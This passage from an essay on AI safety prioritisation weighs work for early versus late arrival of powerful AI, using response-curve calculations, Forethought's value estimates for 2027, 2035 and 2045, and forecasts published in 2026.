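Moving people also changes p, which the calculation has held fixed. Suppose the 1,000 people start evenly divided among the three futures and β is 1. Moving them to the simple rule's shares of 51%, 47% and 2% raises the overall chance of success by about 3.5 percentage points. The best division, which allows for the changes in p, is about 46%, 54% and nothing for the reckless future, and raises it by 3.7 points. The simple rule therefore achieves more than nine-tenths of the possible improvement. A planner who wants the rest can move some of the people, estimate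 p again and repeat.

The rule is less reliable if β is above 1. Returns then increase at first, so 20 people working on the reckless future might achieve almost nothing while 500 would achieve a lot. The field should then compare a large effort with no effort, because the small share given by the formula could be the worst option.

Much real work helps in more than one future. A project that added the same amount to the log-odds of success in all three futures would be worth 0.106 per unit, the sum of credence × p(1−p) across the three. Work that helped only in the gradual future would be worth 0.054. General work is therefore the better choice if it adds at least about half as much to the log-odds in each future as specialised work adds in its own. Steinhardt gave recruitment, training and building organisations as examples of general work.

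Work aimed at one future can also do harm in another. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* warns that people who focus on the most doomed worlds are drawn to plans that make them worse collaborators, such as backing one AI project to win the race because it seems the safest. Suppose such a plan would raise the chance of success by one percentage point in the reckless future but lower it by half a point in the gradual one, by making other companies hurry. With the credences above, the plan gains 0.2 points and loses 0.3, so it does more harm than good, though a planner who counted only the reckless future would approve it.

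### Choosing a response

The table below sets out the evidence that would support each of the three reasons, and what a planner who accepts it should do.

| Reason | Supporting evidence | Typical error | Correction | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default success | The outcome looks good in an estimate that leaves out the planner's own work, and the methods behind it should still work on more capable AI | Turning "probably fine" into 99%, or assuming that one solved risk means all risks are solved | Name the people whose continued work the estimate assumes, and split the future into safe and unsafe parts | Reduce effort without stopping, aim it at the unsafe part, and consider the risks that remain |
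| Hopelessness | Varied approaches all fail, a large joint effort would fail too, and neither delay nor a milder failure is achievable | Treating the lack of a known method as proof that none exists, or planning around a series of convenient assumptions | Estimate research, delay and milder failures separately, and multiply out the assumptions | Try to gain time or bring in other people; if neither would work, move to a future with better odds |
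| Crowding | Organisations that the planner can name have the staff and money to do the same task, and would do it anyway | Counting promises as work, or dividing by the size of the field when the estimate already includes it | List who is doing each task, and use either a direct estimate or the size of the field | Leave that task for one that nobody is doing, or make everyone else's work more effective |

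## A test case: should planners focus on early or late arrival of powerful AI?

AI safety planners disagree about whether to prepare for powerful AI arriving within a year or two or a decade or more from now. Planners who focus on early arrival point out that few other people will have acted by then, so each person's work makes more difference. Others focus on late arrival because they think an early one leaves too little time to do much, and because they will have more money and staff and a better understanding of the problem later. Those who focus on early arrival usually answer that a late arrival may go well anyway, or that governments and companies will be doing most of the work by then.

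All three reasons for discounting a future appear in this dispute, along with several arguments that don't fit any of them.

### Sorting the arguments

Oscar Delaney separates how likely each timeline is from how much people can do in it, and lists nine considerations. The last column of the table labels each one with its reason for discounting the other future. Delaney doesn't use these labels.

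| Consideration | Favours | Reason for discounting the other future |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people will get the chance to work on safety if AI comes early | Early | Crowding |
| People can better predict which companies, methods and politicians will matter | Early | None of the three |
| If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger lies in unusually early arrivals | Early | Default success |
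| Switching from early plans to late ones is easier than the reverse | Early | None of the three |
| Many people in the field are junior and will have more influence later | Late | None of the three |
| Some work needs many steps in sequence, or years of growth | Late | Hopelessness, for slow work only |
| The Trump administration may be unusually unwilling to regulate | Late | Hopelessness, for some policy work only |
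| If catastrophe is very likely, the worlds that survive are mostly late ones | Late | Hopelessness |
| The very best futures may be easier to reach with more time | Late | None of the three |

Four of the nine arguments concern what the planner knows, how flexible the plans are, how much influence the planner will have, and how much is at stake, rather than default success, hopelessness or crowding. Someone who tried to sort every argument into the three reasons would have to omit or misclassify these four.

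If AI arrives next year, there is too little time for a ten-year research programme. That makes the programme a bad choice, but the future is hopeless only if nothing faster would help either. The argument about the Trump administration has the same limit. It is also weaker than it looks, because the administration held back several advanced models in 2026.

The two considerations about the likelihood of catastrophe rest on the same response curve but lead to opposite priorities. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of success at 70% if AI comes early and 98% if it comes late. The slope p(1−p) is then about 11 times as steep in the early future. For a pessimist who puts the chances at 1% and 20%, the slope is about 16 times as steep in the late one. Even if they agree on when AI will arrive, the optimist could be right, by their own estimates, to work on the early future and the pessimist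 to work on the late one.

### What is a world without takeover worth?

In January 2026 William MacAskill and Mia Taylor of Forethought added a consideration they thought was neglected. Work to prevent AI takeover is worth more if the future without a takeover would be good, and how good it would be may depend on when powerful AI arrives. They compared three dates for the full automation of AI research.

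| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Very likely one of today's leading American companies | Probably the United States, but possibly China, new companies or a government project | The United States or China, about equally likely |
| The world at the time | Much like today's, with little use of AI outside software | Has lived with AI at today's level or above for years, perhaps with a slump in between | AI is probably deep in the economy |
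| Takeoff | Rapid, driven mostly by better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still, perhaps with long use of human-level AI workers |
| People working on safety | Fairly rich, but unable to spend most of the money in time | More time to grow and learn | Two more decades of growth, but perhaps few good uses for the money |

MacAskill and Taylor assumed that nearly all the value lies in reaching a "near-best" future. They estimated the value of each world by multiplying together the chances of avoiding the main ways to miss that future. Each chance in the next table is conditional on humanity having avoided takeover and everything listed in the rows above.

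| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
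| Published value | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. The other catastrophes are mainly wars and engineered pandemics. Values are good enough if people who hold them would arrive at the right ones after careful reflection. That reflection fails if, for example, people fix their values too early or AI spreads ideas that corrupt them, and bargaining fails if groups with different values can't strike deals that suit them all. A fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future once all this has gone well, is set to 1 for every date. (Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, so the published 0.14 seems to be a slip.)

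Both authors give the middle date the highest value, and Taylor's estimates of the risk of concentrated power show one reason. If AI research is automated in 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive advantage over every rival, and a 22% chance of a coup if it gets one. That amounts to about 19 percentage points of risk, and China adds about five. If it is automated in 2045 instead, the American share falls to two or three points. But China contributes 25, because Taylor gives it a 50% chance of the decisive advantage and thinks that would lead to extreme concentration about half the time.

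Forethought says extreme concentration of power is the main thing that lowers the value of the 2027 world. But in the table, the row for concentration of power accounts for less than a fifth of the gap between 2027 and 2035. Nearly all the rest comes from the rows on values and reflection, where Taylor calls the numbers "illegible guesses" and MacAskill is "particularly un-confident" about one of them. The rows overlap in meaning, though, because MacAskill counts rule by, say, 100 people under values.

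### The break-even rule

The value for 2035 is about 1.29 times the value for 2027 by Taylor's estimates, and 1.54 times by MacAskill's. A person's work against takeover therefore has more leverage in the 2027 future only if, for every percentage point it could cut from the risk in the 2035 future, it could cut more than about 1.29 points (Taylor) or 1.54 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 future.

By the same division, work aimed at 2045 needs to cut risk by 93% more than work aimed at 2035 using Taylor's numbers, or 58% more using MacAskill's. Correcting the slip lowers Taylor's figure to about 75%.

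MacAskill's figures are around a quarter of Taylor's, mostly because MacAskill is far more doubtful that anyone in power will have good enough values. This disagreement hardly affects the rule, which uses only the ratio between the figures for different dates.

The rule depends far more on the assumption that a near-best future is what counts. Many people who work against takeover would be happy with any world without a dictator or a catastrophe, whatever its values. If only the first two rows matter, 2035 is better than 2027 by just 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's, and the value of the surviving world hardly affects the choice.

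MacAskill and Taylor had doubts about their work, which they published as a rough research note. They first thought the surviving world would probably be better if AI came later, because an early arrival seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds mainly after considering how China's chances grow with time. They wrote that a slightly different model, or making the estimates "on a different day", could easily have put 2027 first. They thought the important point was conceptual, that planners must consider the value of the surviving world as well as the risk of takeover. The difference between 29% and 54% is therefore not worth arguing about, and a researcher who expects to achieve about 40% more in the early future should treat the choice as a tie.

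### Researchers, funders and people improving the surviving world

Forethought's advice to each person depends on how much they can do in the time available. It thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once plausibly pass the break-even test and should work on early arrival. Few people can do that work, and there is no time to train many more.

Funders should concentrate on scenarios where powerful AI arrives closer to 2035. Even if AI safety funders had tens of billions of dollars to spend before the end of 2027, they would struggle to find projects that could use the money well. Later arrival leaves time to build organisations. With a slower takeoff, once one AI worker could do the job safely, funders might also be able to hire as many equally skilled ones as they wanted.

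For work on trajectory impact, which aims to improve the world that follows if humanity avoids takeover, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on much later dates, such as 2045. This work helps only if there is no takeover, and Forethought expects takeover to be less likely if AI arrives late. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% with an early arrival and 90% with a late one (invented figures), the same improvement would have 1.5 times as much expected value if AI arrived late.

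So two people can agree that a late arrival will probably avoid takeover, and one will discount that future for this reason while the other favours it. Whether an arrival date counts as "default success" depends on which kind of work is being planned.

Two considerations complicate this advice. First, if training on human text makes AI systems easier to align, an early arrival built on current methods might be safer than a later one built on something else. This is a default-success argument about the early future, contrary to the usual assumption that early arrival is more dangerous. Second, people who care about safety currently have unusually good access to the leading companies, and Forethought expects them to lose much of it if governments take over AI projects or the lead passes to China. Losing that access would make trajectory work harder in late futures even if the work were still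 badly needed and nobody else were doing it, so this reason is distinct from crowding and hopelessness.

### Do growing resources favour late arrival?

One of the main arguments for focusing on late arrival is that planners' resources compound over time. Forethought estimates that effective altruism, the charitable movement behind much AI safety work, has grown 10–25% a year. At that rate, a planner's resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035.

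But other people's resources grow as well. In the version of the response curve that includes crowding, a small contribution x raises the chance of success by βp(1−p) × x/E, where E is everyone's combined effort. The gain depends on the planner's share of the total. If a foundation's budget and the whole field both grow sixfold, the foundation's share stays the same, so growth gives it no more influence over the outcome unless p changes.

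The number of people working full-time on AI safety grew by roughly 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. If that continued, a planner whose resources grew by 25% a year would have about 40% of their original share of the field after eight years. Hiring AI workers wouldn't necessarily prevent this decline, because everyone else could hire them too.

Growth in the field is good for the world because more total effort makes success more likely. But it gives one planner a reason to expect more leverage later only if that planner's resources will grow faster than the field's. Better understanding doesn't fall under default success, hopelessness or crowding, but it is a stronger reason to expect more leverage later because it can make each person's work more useful even in a crowded field.

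### Work that can't wait

One reader of Delaney's list thought another argument mattered most. On this argument, people should start with work for an early arrival of AI, because it can't wait, whereas work for a late arrival can be postponed with little loss. They should turn to the late-arrival work if powerful AI has not arrived by then.

The strength of this argument depends on how much value a project loses by waiting. Suppose a planner gives early arrival a 20% chance and late arrival an 80% chance, and has one project for each future that would do one unit of good if that future arrives. The early project must be done now or never, so doing it now is worth 0.2 units in expectation. The late project can wait two years, so doing it now gains only what the delay would lose. If the delay would lose a tenth of the project's value, that gain is 0.08 units, and the early project should go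 first even though early arrival is only a quarter as likely. The late project should go first if it would lose more than a quarter of its value by waiting.

Work that takes years to grow can pass that test. If a recruitment programme grows by 10% a year, starting two years late makes it about 17% smaller at any later date. If it grows by 25% a year, the loss is 36%, so the planner should start now. Delaney makes the same exception for building a community, which nobody can rush at the end. Research that must be done in many successive stages may lose all its value if it starts too late.

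The problem with this argument is that it will be just as persuasive next year. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by then, the planner can again put off everything that isn't urgent, and may reach 2035 with none of the slow work done. Reserving part of the budget for slow work avoids this.

A planner can accept that work on late-arrival scenarios has high leverage and still do it second because of timing. That decision doesn't imply that those scenarios will go well by default, are hopeless or already have enough people working on them.

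### Three times the weight, or a third

Multiplier's proposal quantifies several of these considerations. Trevor Levin's starting weights for when the most important decisions about AI will be made were 15%, 25%, 20% and 40%. Multiplying the first by 3 and the last by 1/3, then rescaling all four to total 100%, gave about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

Many important decisions will come after powerful AI arrives. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates Levin uses, gives a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research by September 2028, but puts only 15% of the important decisions before 2029. After that automation, people will still have a lot to decide, such as how to use the new abilities, if they can still decide anything. A planner who treated the arrival date as a deadline would undervalue work that helps afterwards.

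Levin's example of a master's degree in public policy shows how much the multipliers matter. The student would be away in 2027 and 2028, and then have 40% more impact each year until 2036. With a single deadline at the end of 2033, the two options tie, because five years at 1.4 equal seven years at 1. Weighting the periods by important decisions, with no multipliers, gives 60 units without the degree and 63 with it. With the multipliers, the totals are about 87 without the degree and 60 with it.

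The degree is the worse choice if work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years. Levin's multiplier of 3 could therefore be much too high without changing the advice.

Levin's argument that more people will work on the problem later is a crowding argument, but his other argument for the multiplier, that work on early arrival is easier to aim because the situation is more predictable, fits none of the three reasons. It would be useful to estimate the two effects separately, because if thousands of people moved into early-arrival work next month, only the crowding part of the threefold multiplier would shrink.

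### What the November forecasts change

The leverage estimates so far don't measure how likely each date is, and forecasts have moved a lot in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, had moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI that a company would keep over all its human software engineers.

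The November forecasts went further. METR's evaluators had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times. Even their most aggressive model had given that less than a 4% chance for that month. In response, they used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Simple extrapolations mostly pointed to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, and a later median when the runs also had to match an estimate for May 2026.

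Their resulting forecast of 2027 was a large change, because even Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest arrival, had previously given only a 50% chance of arrival before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Other well-informed people disagree. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo put the chance that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029 at over 50%, while Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put it at around 20%. Erdil doubts that better software alone can set off a long run of ever faster progress, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040.

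With these credences included in the break-even rule, early work is the better choice if the early-to-medium ratio of credences times the early-to-medium ratio of risk reductions is more than 1.29 (Taylor) or 1.54 (MacAskill). The table shows how many points of takeover risk the work must remove in the 2027 future for every point it would remove in the 2035 future. The 2027 credences are round numbers loosely based on each forecast, and the 2035 credences are invented.

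| Forecast | Credence in the 2027 future | Credence in the 2035 future | Points needed (Taylor) | Points needed (MacAskill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credences | Same | Same | 1.29 | 1.54 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 60% | 25% | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Mowshowitz | 45% | 35% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Erdil | 20% | 30% | 1.9 | 2.3 |

A researcher who can remove 1.5 points in the early future for every point in the later one should choose early arrival under the forecasts in the second and third rows, but 2035 under Erdil's. A funder who can remove only half a point in the early future for every point in the later one should choose 2035 in every row, although the choice is close under the first forecast. Each person's leverage is the same in every row, so the researcher's choice changes only because the forecast does.

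The November forecast also assumes that nobody substantially slows AI down. A planner who gives such a slowdown a 25% chance should lower the 60% to 45% and move the other 15 percentage points to later dates.

Changing the credences can have the same effect as Levin's multipliers. If the important decisions were split 35%, 30%, 15% and 20% between the same four periods (invented figures), the total would be 80 without the degree and 63 with it, so the student should skip the degree even if leverage is the same in every period.

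In practice, leverage wouldn't stay fixed. When MacAskill and Taylor wrote, the end of 2027 was almost two years away, and by December 2026 it was less than 13 months away. Early arrival had come to look more likely, but there was also less time to prepare for it, so an 18-month project is now more likely to finish too late. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are working on plans that are unlikely to pay off within six to 12 months. Jurkovic proposes that they instead persuade the companies to slow down or pause, lobby California to require it, and lobby the federal government if an incident about ten times as serious as the Hugging Face attack occurs.

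This is how a planner should respond when early arrival looks hopeless only for slow work. If the campaigns succeeded, they would also make early arrival less likely and later arrival more likely, and slow work could still help if AI arrived later. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't.
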